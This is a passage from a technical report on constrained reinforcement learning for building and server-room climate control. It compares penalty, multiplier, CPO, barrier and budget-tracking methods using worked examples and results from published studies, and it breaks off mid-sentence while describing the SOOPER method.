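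Some of this evidence is weaker for cooling than it looks. A pendulum earns the most reward when upright, in the middle of its safe set, so keeping it there doesn't reduce the reward. In the server room, extra caution uses power; the larger safety margin in the previous section's example raised consumption by about 6%. Ceusters and colleagues' task does trade cost against comfort, but their reward also penalised any mismatch in heat. The trained agents settled near 10% and gained little by approaching the 15% limit.

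An unshielded agent is also a weak baseline, since it may have learned a poor policy. None of these studies measured the performance lost to caution, which is the gap between the best policy limited to verified actions and the best policy that can use any safe action.

The savings lost to the check depend mostly on how fast the model must assume the room can warm. If engineers can only rule out warming of more than 1 °C per step, the check allows the chiller to switch off only at 19 °C or below. That is just above the bottom of the recommended range for server rooms, so the agent would almost never switch it off. If years of records show no warming faster than 0.6 °C per step, engineers can raise the threshold to 22.2 °C and recover most of the savings. The guarantee then holds only as long as the room never warms faster than it did in those records.

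## Soft constraints through penalties, multipliers and budgets

Checking every setpoint in advance requires a model that predicts whether it will breach the limit. Where no such model exists, or where an hour that is too warm does little harm, the designer can build the limit into the agent's training instead. The agent can then choose any of the five setpoints at any time, and it learns from its own breaches how close to the limit it can operate.

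The simplest way is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward:

$$r'_t = r_t - w\,c_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of degrees over the limit and $w$ is a weight, in kilowatts per degree if the reward is minus the power used. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use this reward, but $w$ is difficult to choose.

On the hot afternoon described earlier, a weight of 20 was enough to stop the agent from choosing 10 °C water, which would have saved 5 kW but exceeded the limit by 0.3 degrees. On a milder afternoon, the same setpoint might save the same 5 kW but exceed the limit by only 0.1 degrees. The penalty for this smaller breach outweighs the saving only if $w$ exceeds 50. With $w = 20$, the agent would therefore respect the limit on the hottest days and slightly exceed it on mild ones.

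Sanchez and Cai (2025), in *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies*, measured how much the weight matters. Their agents pick the temperature setpoint of a simulated office, where electricity costs $0.222 per kilowatt-hour from noon to 6 p.m. and $0.077 the rest of the day. A breach at noon saves nearly three times as much as the same breach at 10 a.m., so a weight that works in the morning can fail in the afternoon. Sanchez and Cai trained proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm with no built-in constraint handling, with four different weights. The savings are relative to a controller that minimises energy use within the comfort band.

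| Penalty weight | Saving on the electricity bill | Breaches over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.2% | 155.4 degree-steps |
| 0.1 | 25.9% | 121.4 degree-steps |
| 1 | 9.0% | 5.5 degree-steps |
| 10 | 8.4% | 0.36 degree-steps |

Nearly all of the change happens between 0.1 and 1, so the search covered ten weights in that range, with ten training runs each. Every weight up to 0.4 left at least 30 degree-steps of breaches. At two simulated years per run, this search alone took 200 years of building operation, so it could only be done in a simulator.

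### A penalty that adjusts itself

An algorithm can also adjust the weight during training. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost. The CMDP asks for the largest $J_R$ with $J_C \le d$. The Lagrangian combines the two in one expression, with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Suppose an opponent picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is within its budget, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_R$. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can push $L$ down without limit by raising $\lambda$. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the solution of the original problem:

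$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ L(\pi,\lambda).$$

In practice, algorithms take turns. With $\lambda$ fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, and the agent maximises $J_R - \lambda J_C$. That is the fixed-penalty problem with $w = \lambda$. With the policy fixed, $L$ changes with $\lambda$ at the rate $-(J_C - d)$, so a downhill step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big).$$

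The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the multiplier from becoming negative, which would turn the penalty into a bonus for breaches.

Suppose the server room has just two policies. Policy X uses 110 kW and never breaches the limit. Policy Y uses 100 kW and breaches it 10% of the time. The operator allows breaches 5% of the time, so $d = 0.05$. The agent picks the policy with the lower penalised power, which is 110 for X and $100 + 0.1\lambda$ for Y. The two are equal at $\lambda = 100$. With $\eta = 200$, each update moves the multiplier by $200 \times 0.05 = 10$:

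| $\lambda$ | Penalised power of X | Penalised power of Y | Choice | Next $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 110 | 108.5 | Y | 95 |
| 95 | 110 | 109.5 | Y | 105 |
| 105 | 110 | 110.5 | X | 95 |
| 95 | 110 | 109.5 | Y | 105 |

From here on the agent alternates between X and Y forever. A smaller $\eta$ keeps $\lambda$ closer to 100 but doesn't stop the alternation.

The best answer is a mix of the two policies. If the agent uses Y on a share $p$ of days and X on the rest, it averages $110 - 10p$ kW and breaches the limit a fraction $0.1p$ of the time. The budget allows $p = 0.5$, which gives 105 kW. No fixed penalty weight leads the agent to this even mix. It always chooses Y if the weight is below 100 and X if it is above 100. At exactly 100, every mix has the same score, so the agent has no reason to prefer the even one.

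The alternating agent reaches the right average over the course of training, but an engineer can install only one policy at the end. If the last update produces Y, the plant will run with twice the permitted breaches. Keeping several policies from late in training and choosing one at random each morning would restore the average.

A multiplier near 100 means that each extra percentage point of budget saves 1 kW, so a 6% budget would bring the power down to 104 kW. BCOOLER's facility managers couldn't name a penalty for a breach. With this method they would name a tolerance, and the algorithm would work out the penalty.

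### Meeting the threshold by breaching the limit

The 105 kW solution uses the entire 5% budget, which averages 72 minutes of overheating a day. All of it falls on the days with policy Y, so half of all days have about two hours and 24 minutes of overheating. Policy X, which never breaches the limit, was available throughout, but the agent gains nothing from leaving part of the budget unused.

The operator may have meant the 5% as a tolerance for bad luck. The agent learns to use all of it even without bad luck, so any bad luck pushes the total above 5%. This is another reason to give the agent a stricter threshold than the operator's own.

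### Multipliers with neural networks

In practice, an agent's neural network changes a little with each update rather than jumping between two policies, so it takes time to respond to a new multiplier. By the time the breaches have fallen to 5%, $\lambda$ may already be far too high, and the policy becomes too cautious. The same kind of lag makes the temperature swing above and below the setpoint when a thermostat is badly tuned. The plain multiplier update accumulates past errors, like the integral term of a PID controller. Some versions add the proportional and derivative terms to damp the swings, as a temperature controller can.

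The algorithm also has to estimate $J_C$. Many versions train a cost critic, a second network that predicts an action's future cost just as a Q function predicts its future reward. Zhang, Frison and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control*, explain that in heating systems the critic tends to underestimate the cost because most recorded steps contain no breach. The policy then looks compliant, and the multiplier falls when it should rise.

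Markowitz and Drenkow, in *Efficient HVAC Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning and EnergyPlus*, compared a learned multiplier with a hand-weighted reward on a simulated twelve-zone office. The agent with the multiplier used 5.8% less energy than the simulator's built-in controller, and the hand-weighted agent used 7.6% less. We can't judge which is better from energy use alone, because an agent can always save more by letting temperatures drift further. Markowitz and Drenkow value the threshold mainly as a "knob" that lets an operator trade comfort for energy without redesigning the reward.

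### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, keep the budget out of the reward and apply it to each update of the policy instead. Their algorithm, CPO, needs one more quantity, the advantage of an action:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the policy chooses the action itself. A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's usual behaviour. The cost advantage $A_C$ has the same form, and a positive value means the action adds cost.

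CPO first runs the current policy $\pi_k$ and estimates both advantages from the records. It then looks for the new policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[A(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[A_C(s,a)]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

The expectations use the states that the old policy visited and the actions that the new policy would take there, so the left side of the first constraint is a forecast of the new policy's cost. This forecast is less reliable when the two policies differ greatly, so the second constraint limits how far the action probabilities may move in one update, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The set of policies within this limit is called the trust region.

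This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO approximates its functions with linear and quadratic ones, then shortens the step if the result fails a check on the recorded data. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces the cost as fast as possible and ignores the reward. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one exact update can overshoot the budget.

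In the example with two policies, suppose the agent uses Y on 70% of days and each update can change that share by at most five percentage points. The expected breach share is 7%, which is over budget, and one update can lower it only to 6.5%. CPO therefore takes recovery steps to 65, 60, 55 and 50%. The agent stays at 50% because the constraint holds there, any increase in Y would break it, and any decrease would use more power. In this idealised case, CPO settles on the even mixture without alternating.

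### Log barriers

A log barrier is a penalty that gets steeper as the policy approaches its budget. If $x = J_C - d$ is the amount over budget, which is negative for a compliant policy, the penalty is

$$\psi(x) = -\frac{1}{\mu}\log(-x).$$

The penalty grows without limit as $x$, the expected cost minus the budget, approaches zero from below. Its slope, $1/(\mu|x|)$, acts as the penalty weight at each point. With $\mu = 10$, the weight is 0.1 when the expected cost is 1 below the budget, 1 when it is 0.1 below and 10 when it is 0.01 below. The designer chooses how sharply the weight rises rather than a fixed weight.

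The logarithm doesn't exist once the policy is over budget, and an untrained network often starts there. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues use, called CSAC-LB, therefore starts from a version that continues as a straight line near the limit:

$$\tilde\psi(x)=\begin{cases}-\dfrac{\log(-x)}{\mu} & \text{if } x\le-1/\mu^2,\\[8pt] \mu x+\dfrac{1+2\log\mu}{\mu} & \text{if } x>-1/\mu^2.\end{cases}$$

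The two pieces meet with the same value and the same slope, $\mu$. A policy over budget now has a finite penalty that pushes it back toward the budget. But the weight can't exceed $\mu$, so beyond the limit this is again a penalty with a fixed weight.

The usual barrier pushes even a compliant policy slightly away from the limit, which uses extra energy. CSAC-LB removes this push by using $\tilde\psi(\max(x,0)-1)$, which keeps the penalty flat until the estimated cost reaches the budget. The weight is only 0.1 just past the budget and 0.2 at half a unit over, and it reaches 10 only when the cost is almost a full unit over. CSAC-LB also trains two cost critics and uses the higher estimate to counter the underestimation described above.

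### A heat pump in two buildings

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods in 2024 on two simulated buildings, an old one with poor insulation and a newer one. Every 15 minutes, the agent sets the temperature of the water leaving a heat pump to keep the room at 20 °C. Each agent trained for 10,000 simulated days, and the evaluation covered a full year. In half of the tests, Zhang and colleagues added random errors to the sensor readings. They call a result acceptable if the average deviation is below 0.05 °C and the largest is below 2.5 °C.

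The comparison includes two agents with fixed penalties, one of 2 and the other of 30, for each step that breaches a constraint. It also includes an agent with a Lagrange multiplier, CPO, and model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with the simulator's own equations. The energy figures are in kilowatt-hours per year.

| Method | Old building | Old, noisy | New building | New, noisy | Cases acceptable on both limits |
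|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 2 | 3,803 | 4,017 | 1,433 | 1,569 | 4 of 4 |
| Penalty of 30 | 4,729 | 5,542 | 1,897 | 2,588 | 4 of 4 |
| Multiplier | 3,452 | 3,584 | 852 | 797 | 0 of 4 |
| CPO | 19,724 | 24,269 | 30,900 | 27,564 | 4 of 4 |
| CSAC-LB | 3,652 | 3,608 | 1,178 | 1,312 | 2 of 4 |
| MPC | 3,451 | 4,450 | 1,186 | 1,819 | 2 of 4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that CSAC-LB strikes the best balance, though this is less clear by their own criteria. CSAC-LB missed narrowly in two cases, averaging 0.060 and 0.073 °C, as one might expect from a barrier that only weakly penalizes small overruns of the budget. The plain penalty of 2 met both limits in every case but used 4 to 22% more energy, so an operator who needs the limits met would choose it.

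That result shows that a constrained algorithm isn't automatically better than a well-chosen penalty, but the weight still has to be found. Energy use was 24 to 65% higher with the penalty of 30 than with the penalty of 2, and an engineer couldn't have known from the building's description which to try.

The multiplier method failed badly, with average deviations of 0.2 to 0.56 °C and a largest deviation of 5.7 °C. CPO kept the rooms warm by using 5 to 26 times as much energy as CSAC-LB, and its energy use kept rising during training. All the learning agents shared the same network design and settings, so some of CPO's high energy use may be due to settings that didn't suit it.

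### Shifting cooling to cheaper hours

CPO did much better for Sanchez and Cai. Their office saves money by cooling the room in the morning, while electricity is cheap, and letting it warm up through the afternoon. They compared CPO with an MPC that minimises the electricity bill using the building's exact equations and a perfect weather forecast. No controller in a real building would have both, so the MPC's savings are close to the most one could achieve without breaches.

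In their earlier conference paper, Sanchez and Cai reported savings of 22.7% for CPO and 20% for MPC. CPO saved more because it breached the comfort band by 12 degree-steps in total, while MPC never breached it. CPO's reward counted dollars rather than energy, and it used 22% more energy than the energy-minimising controller because a room cooled early loses some of that cooling before it is needed.

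The journal version averages ten training runs and gives MPC a 24-hour prediction horizon instead of 12. MPC then saved 22.5%, while CPO with the same kind of neural network saved 12.3% on average. CPO's results varied widely with the random seed, with one of the best runs saving 20.3% and the worst 11.1%. When Sanchez and Cai replaced the networks with simple linear functions, training became steadier, the average saving rose to 16.1%, and breaches over 30 days fell from 4.2 to 1.3 degree-steps. The best linear run saved 22.7%, slightly more than MPC, again helped by small breaches.

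The 16.1% saving is the more useful figure for deciding whether to use the method. The agent achieved about 71% of MPC's saving without seeing the building's equations. Its advantage over a fixed penalty is smaller than the abstract suggests. PPO with a penalty weight of 1 saved 9.0% with 5.5 degree-steps of breaches, close to CPO with the same kind of network. PPO with a weight of 10 had fewer breaches than any version of CPO but saved only 8.4%. Sanchez and Cai gave the linear functions only to the constrained agent, so part of its lead over PPO may come from the simpler functions.

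They also varied the threshold from 0 to 5. The agent worked well at 0.1, and even at 5 it had far fewer breaches than the agents with low penalties, for a similar bill. CPO is unstable near zero because it solves only an approximation of its problem. Small errors can put the policy over the threshold, and the agent then uses its updates for recovery steps and stops lowering the bill.

### Carrying the remaining budget

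All of these methods limit an average over many runs, so a single day can still go far over. To control each day separately, the designer can add the remaining budget to the agent's state. The server room's agent would then know, along with the temperatures and the load, how many degree-steps it had left. The budget starts at $b_0 = d$ and shrinks with each breach:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t - c_t.$$

With discounting, the right side becomes $(b_t - c_t)/\gamma$, which expresses what is left in terms of the next step.

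Aivar Sootla and colleagues published a version of this idea in 2022 as Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented". The agent gets its normal reward as long as the budget $b_t$ is at or above zero. Once $b_t$ falls below zero, the agent gets a large penalty at every step instead. This removes the separate constraint, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent.

The policy can now depend on what has already happened that day. With 0.5 degree-steps left in the budget, the agent might choose a setpoint that takes the air to 27.4 °C, but with 0.05 left it would choose colder water in the same weather.

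In the example with two policies, a 5% budget is 4.8 of the day's 96 steps. An agent that observes its remaining budget can start each day with Y and switch to X after the fourth breach. If Y's breaches are spread evenly, the switch happens about 42% of the way through the day, and the average power is 105.8 kW. This uses 0.8 kW more than the even mixture, but it keeps every day within 5%, whereas half of all days under the mixture were at 10%.

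The agent still plans its breaches. Because the budget resets at midnight, it could use its four breaches in the last hour of one day and four more in the first hour of the next, which is two hours of overheating in a row. A budget over a rolling 24 hours would prevent this but would require a larger state. To stay within the limit, the agent also has to predict which setpoints might lead to two more breaches when only one is left in the budget. And because the penalty is finite, the agent has to learn to avoid it like any other loss.

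### Aiming for zero breaches

A policy that meets a threshold of zero never breaches the limit, so in principle these methods could enforce a hard constraint. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues that in practice, policies trained with earlier methods either keep breaching the limit or stop doing their task.

Their argument against multipliers follows from the update rule. With $d = 0$, $J_C - d$ can never be negative, so $\lambda$ never decreases. If $\lambda$ starts low, the agent breaches the limit for a long time. If it grows too high, the agent remains too cautious.

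The problem with CPO is its recovery step. Wagner and colleagues give a small example where the agent can enter a second state, in which one action is safe and earns a reward and another incurs a cost. The best policy enters this state and takes the safe action, but the recovery step teaches the agent to stop entering because that reduces the cost fastest. If the untrained agent enters 10% of the time, CPO never gets more than 10% of the available reward. In a cooling plant, the second state might be free cooling with the compressors off, which saves a lot of energy if the agent handles it correctly. An agent trained this way would avoid free cooling instead of learning how to use it.

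SB-TRPO asks for less at each update. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest cost that any policy in the trust region can reach. The new policy must satisfy

$$J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big),$$

and among the policies that do, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reward. With $\beta = 1$ this is CPO. With $\beta = 0.75$, the setting in the main experiments, the policy must achieve three quarters of the possible cost reduction and can use the remaining freedom to earn reward.

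The algorithm computes the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then blends them. Suppose the cost step would lower the expected cost by 2 and the reward step would raise it by 1. The required reduction is $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$. If the blend gives weight $m$ to the cost step and $1-m$ to the reward step, the expected cost changes by $(1-m) - 2m$, which equals $-1.5$ when $m = 5/6$.

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten earlier algorithms on seven simulated robot tasks, with every cost limit set to zero. On three easier tasks, SB-TRPO avoided breaches in 98 to 100% of episodes. For the four harder tasks, each entry in the table gives the share of episodes without a breach, followed by the average reward when episodes with a breach count as zero. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian both use a multiplier.

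| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 77%, −1.2 | 59%, −0.29 | 78%, −0.49 |
| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 93%, −1.3 | 65%, −0.13 | 89%, −0.19 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 47%, 1.3 | 79%, 0.09 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 45%, 1.2 | 75%, 0.23 |

These results support the argument about earlier methods. CPO is usually safer but earns negative reward, and PPO-Lagrangian either fails at the task or breaches the limit in about half of its episodes. SB-TRPO completes the task every time but breaches the limit in 21 to 34% of episodes, which is too often for a limit that must hold. Although the title mentions hard constraints, the method never checks an action before the robot carries it out, so in this report's terms the constraint is soft, with a budget of zero.

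Changing $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.9 traded reward against safety almost linearly. The designer therefore still has to choose a trade-off, though the results weren't very sensitive to it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the remaining breaches come partly from sparse data about costs, which affects every method of this kind. The safer a policy becomes, the fewer breaches it has to learn from. If the server room overheats once in 100 days, a month of records will usually contain no breach, so the policy's estimated cost will be zero even though its true cost is higher. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding a safeguard at run time.

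### When a soft constraint is the better choice

Constrained RL algorithms also do poorly on some industrial scheduling problems. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested five algorithms, including CPO and two Lagrangian methods, on eight planning problems for which a conventional solver can find the true optimum. On four of them, such as deciding when to run power generators, at least one algorithm did reasonably well. On the other four, none came close to the optimum. In a fuel-blending problem with a possible profit of 1,800, every algorithm earned about zero and still broke the limits.

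Reward should never be read alone, as a problem about expanding a power grid shows. One Lagrangian agent scored −19, beating the optimum of −267.7, by breaking the constraints on an enormous scale, with a cost of 689,140. Ramanujam and colleagues blame the failures mainly on decisions about whole units or on/off choices and on constraints that link one period to the next. They call for methods that enforce hard constraints while choosing the action. A requirement that a chiller stay off for two hours is a constraint of this type, and a check can enforce it with one inequality.

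Soft constraints suit limits on quantities that add up, such as hours of discomfort, wear on a compressor or time spent above a recommended temperature. They also suit plants where nobody can bound the disturbances, and states where no available setpoint satisfies the limit. In those cases a hard check cannot help choose a setpoint, but a soft method can still steer the choice toward a smaller breach.

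The choice of soft method depends on what the operator knows. If a contract refunds the customer a fixed amount for every degree-hour above 27 °C, that amount is the right penalty, and an agent that sometimes incurs it is behaving correctly. If the operator can state a tolerance but not a price for exceeding it, a multiplier or CPO can use the tolerance directly. If the tolerance applies to each day, the state should include the remaining budget.

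All of these agents learn by breaching the limit. Sanchez and Cai's agent needed more than ten months of data to reach a reasonable policy, and Zhang and colleagues' trained for the equivalent of 27 years. Soft methods don't need an explicit model to enforce the limit, but in every study here the agent trained in a simulator, which still required building a model.

A plant can also use both kinds of constraint, such as the soft limit at 27 °C and the hard limit at 32 °C suggested earlier for the server room. A budget for degree-steps above 27 °C would let the agent save energy by allowing mild breaches, and the five degrees between the limits would leave room for a check on every setpoint to intervene before the air reached 32 °C.

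## What the guarantees promise and what they assume

A method with a proof of safety can still let the server room overheat, because proofs differ in what they guarantee. A proof may limit the average cost over many days, the probability of a breach, or the temperature at every step. It may cover every policy the agent tries in training or only the last one. Checking actions gives the strictest guarantee so far, which covers every step as long as the model is right. Other methods have weaker guarantees, and their conditions are often harder to meet than they seem.

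### From one decision to a whole day

Suppose each decision has a 99% chance of keeping the inlet air at or below 27 °C until the next one. The agent makes 96 decisions a day. If the breaches are independent, the chance of a day without one is

$$0.99^{96} \approx 0.38,$$

so the room overheats on 62% of days.

In a real room the breaches would tend to cluster, because a heat wave or a blocked filter affects many decisions in a row. With a safety level of 99% per decision, the share of days without a breach can be anywhere from 4% to 99%. It is 4% if no two breaches fall on the same day, and 99% if they all fall on the same 1% of days.

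The union bound gives a safe figure without any assumption about how breaches cluster, because the chance of at least one breach is never more than the sum of the individual chances. For 95% of days to pass without a breach, it is enough that each decision has at most a $0.05/96 = 0.052\%$ chance of one, or 99.95% safety per decision. Assuming independence would barely relax this limit, to 0.053%. A 95% chance of a whole year without a breach requires a rate of about one breach in 700,000 decisions.

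Such rates are hard to confirm by testing. After $n$ independent decisions without a breach, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about $3/n$. Confirming 0.052% would take 60 days without a breach, and confirming the yearly figure would take 60 years.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) limits the chance of any breach during a run by setting a budget for the average number of breached steps. For the server room, the 95% target becomes a budget of 0.05 breached steps per day, which is stricter than necessary. A policy that breaches the limit for five steps on 4% of days would meet the 95% target, but it averages 0.2 breached steps per day, four times the budget.

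Discounting weakens the guarantee. By the paper's formula, with $\gamma = 0.99$ over 96 steps, a policy that meets the equivalent discounted budget could breach the limit on up to 8.4% of days instead of 5%.

### CPO's bound on the next policy

CPO limits the forecast cost of each new policy, and the forecast can be wrong. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

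Here $\delta$ is the size of the trust region, and $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) cites this worst-case bound as the benefit of CPO over multiplier methods, which have no bound on breaches during training.

With typical numbers, however, the bound is empty. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_C = 1$, the added term is

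$$\frac{0.141 \times 0.99}{0.0001} \approx 1{,}400.$$

If each step costs between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The bound therefore allows an overshoot fourteen times as large as the highest total any policy could reach.

The constants are correct. The proof first bounds the error by $2\gamma\varepsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, and substituting this limit gives the formula. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from adding up costs over time, and the other arises because new actions lead to new states, which the old policy's records may not cover.

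The bound would be useful only if updates were extremely small. Limiting the overshoot to 1 would require $\delta$ to be about five billionths. A shorter horizon doesn't help enough either, since at $\gamma = 0.9$ the added term is 12.7, which exceeds the highest possible cost of 10. The bound becomes trivial as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so *ACPO* (2023), which constrains the long-run average cost without discounting, derives a different one.

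Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that would keep every policy within the threshold if the first one is. It adds a margin to the forecast cost, and this margin grows with the change in the policy. They didn't use the update because the margin grows so steeply for $\gamma$ near 1 that the agent would learn in very small steps.

CPO did much better in experiments than the bound suggests. Simulated robots learned to run in circles or collect objects, and the expected cost settled close to its limit in every task and followed it almost exactly in the simplest ones. A multiplier method with the same trust region often overshot or undershot the limit. In one task, its cost rose sharply when a four-legged robot learned to run. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented breaches in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

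Achiam and colleagues nearly eliminated CPO's remaining overshoot by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. This is good experimental evidence that CPO's errors are usually small, but the theorem adds almost no further support at these settings.

### Why a zero duality gap doesn't give a feasible policy

Multiplier methods rely on a different theorem. In the constrained problem, the policy is chosen first, and then the worst multiplier for that policy. Training solves the problem with the order reversed, and the duality gap is the difference between the best values of the two problems.

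*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every threshold with some margin (Slater's condition).

The proof relies on mixing policies. If we average the shares of time that two policies spend on each state and action, some third policy has exactly those shares, and its reward and cost are the same averages of the two policies' rewards and costs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, meaning that each extra unit of budget brings the same gain or a smaller one. This means a straight line can touch the curve at the chosen budget without passing below it anywhere, and the slope of that line is the best multiplier.

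In the previous section's example, policy X never breaches the limit and policy Y breaches it 10% of the time. With a multiplier of $\lambda$, the penalised power, measured relative to the 5% budget, is $110 - 0.05\lambda$ for X and $100 + 0.05\lambda$ for Y. The lower of these two values is highest at $\lambda = 100$, where both equal 105. The lowest average power within the budget is also 105, so the gap is zero.

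But the theorem shows only that the two values are equal. At $\lambda = 100$, X, Y and every mixture of them score 105, including Y alone, which uses twice the budget. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) explain in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* why such ties are common. Every solution of the constrained problem achieves the best score at the optimal multiplier, but infeasible policies may score equally well. For any fixed multiplier, some deterministic policy is optimal, whereas the constrained problem often requires a random one.

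In their example, an agent moves between a middle place and two outer ones. It must spend at least a third of its time in each outer place and as much of the rest as possible in the middle. Tossing a coin at every step between the two available moves solves the problem. No pair of bonuses for the outer places leads the agent to this policy:

- If both bonuses are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, which is as much as the moves allow.
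- If the larger bonus is above 1, it stays in that outer place forever.
- If both are exactly 1, every policy scores the same.

A multiplier method kept switching between policies throughout 400,000 rounds of training. Their average over time met the requirements, but the individual policies did not.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore keep updating the multiplier after training. The policy takes $\lambda$ as an input, and $\lambda$ rises whenever recorded costs exceed the budget. They prove that the long-run average cost meets the constraint with probability one. The result holds if some policy meets the constraint with a margin, the agent has learned the best policy for each multiplier, and the recorded costs are unbiased. In the server room, this would mean switching between X and Y for as long as the plant runs.

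Neural networks add further conditions. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap stays small if the network can closely imitate any policy, but they note that most networks in use output only an average action and perhaps a spread. Such a network can't choose 6 °C half the time and 10 °C the other half without often choosing something near 8 °C. Their convergence theorem also assumes that each round of training finds nearly the best policy for the current multiplier, and it bounds the value of the reversed problem, not the cost of the final policy. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample showing that the gap can also reopen if the constraint must hold for a range of possible plants.

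### Methods that settle on one policy

One way to stop the switching is to reward the agent slightly for choosing at random. Suppose the bonus makes the agent choose Y with probability

$$P(Y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(10-0.1\lambda)/\tau}},$$

where $10 - 0.1\lambda$ is Y's advantage in penalised power and $\tau$ is the strength of the bonus. As $\lambda$ rises past 100, the agent now shifts gradually from Y to X instead of jumping. With $\tau = 1$ kW and the same step size as before, the multiplier moves from 85 to about 91, then 95, and settles at 100. There the agent chooses X and Y equally often.

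In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this idea to prove that the final policy comes within a chosen error of both the best reward and the threshold. Unlike many earlier proofs for a final policy, theirs doesn't assume that a run could start in any state, which for a plant would include states no operator would allow.

The number of policy-gradient calculations their simplest algorithm needs grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. An earlier method did not need the assumption about starting states, but its number of calculations grew as $1/\epsilon^{10}$, so halving the error took about 1,000 times as many. It also applied only to runs of fixed length. The new proofs cover tables of states and actions and a simple class of policies with linear features,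 but not deep neural networks. They also allow the algorithm to breach the constraints before it reaches its final policy.

### Staying within the budget while learning

If the agent learns on a working plant, every policy it tries must be acceptable. Mestres and colleagues aim for this with robust safe gradient flow (RSGF-RL). It works like the barrier functions described earlier, but it limits changes in the policy's parameters rather than in the room's temperature.

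Let $V$ be the expected cost minus the budget, so that a feasible policy has $V \le 0$. At each update, the algorithm looks for the direction $\xi$ closest to the one that improves the reward fastest, subject to

$$\alpha V + \nabla V^{\top}\xi + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2 \le 0.$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly the policy may use up its remaining budget, and $\beta$ penalises large changes. A policy can change freely when it is far below its budget, but at the budget it can move only in directions that don't raise the cost. If the values are exact and the steps are small enough, a policy that starts within the budget stays within it.

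In practice the algorithm has to estimate $V$ and its gradient from a limited number of runs. Mestres and colleagues prove that if each update has a probability $p$ of a bad estimate, then over $K$ updates, with probability at least $1 - Kp$, no policy exceeds the budget by more than a fixed margin. The margin depends on the sampling error and any bias in the estimates. The proof also assumes that the cost varies smoothly with the parameters and that each update has a solution.

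For a policy with $n$ parameters, the number of runs needed per update is at least

$$N = \frac{2nB^2\ln(4n/p)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $B$ limits the size of each entry in the gradient estimate and $\epsilon$ is the sampling error. Take a small network with 10,000 parameters, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and allow a 5% chance of failure over 1,000 updates. The formula then requires about 41 million runs per update, and in the server room each run is a day.

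The experiments did not meet this condition or the one on step size, as Mestres and colleagues acknowledge. In simulation, they trained a humanoid robot to walk, crawl and squat, and a drone to avoid obstacles. In the squatting task, RSGF-RL was safer than both CPO and a multiplier method. It also earned more reward than CPO and about as much as the multiplier method. Ordinary PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL, but finding the penalty took trial and error. The trained policies then worked on the real robots without further learning, so the tests don't show that RSGF-RL could protect a real machine during training.

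Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, did train on a real machine. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that already meets the budget, which they call the prior policy. In a cooling plant, this could be the old control rules. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the action and then follows the prior policy:

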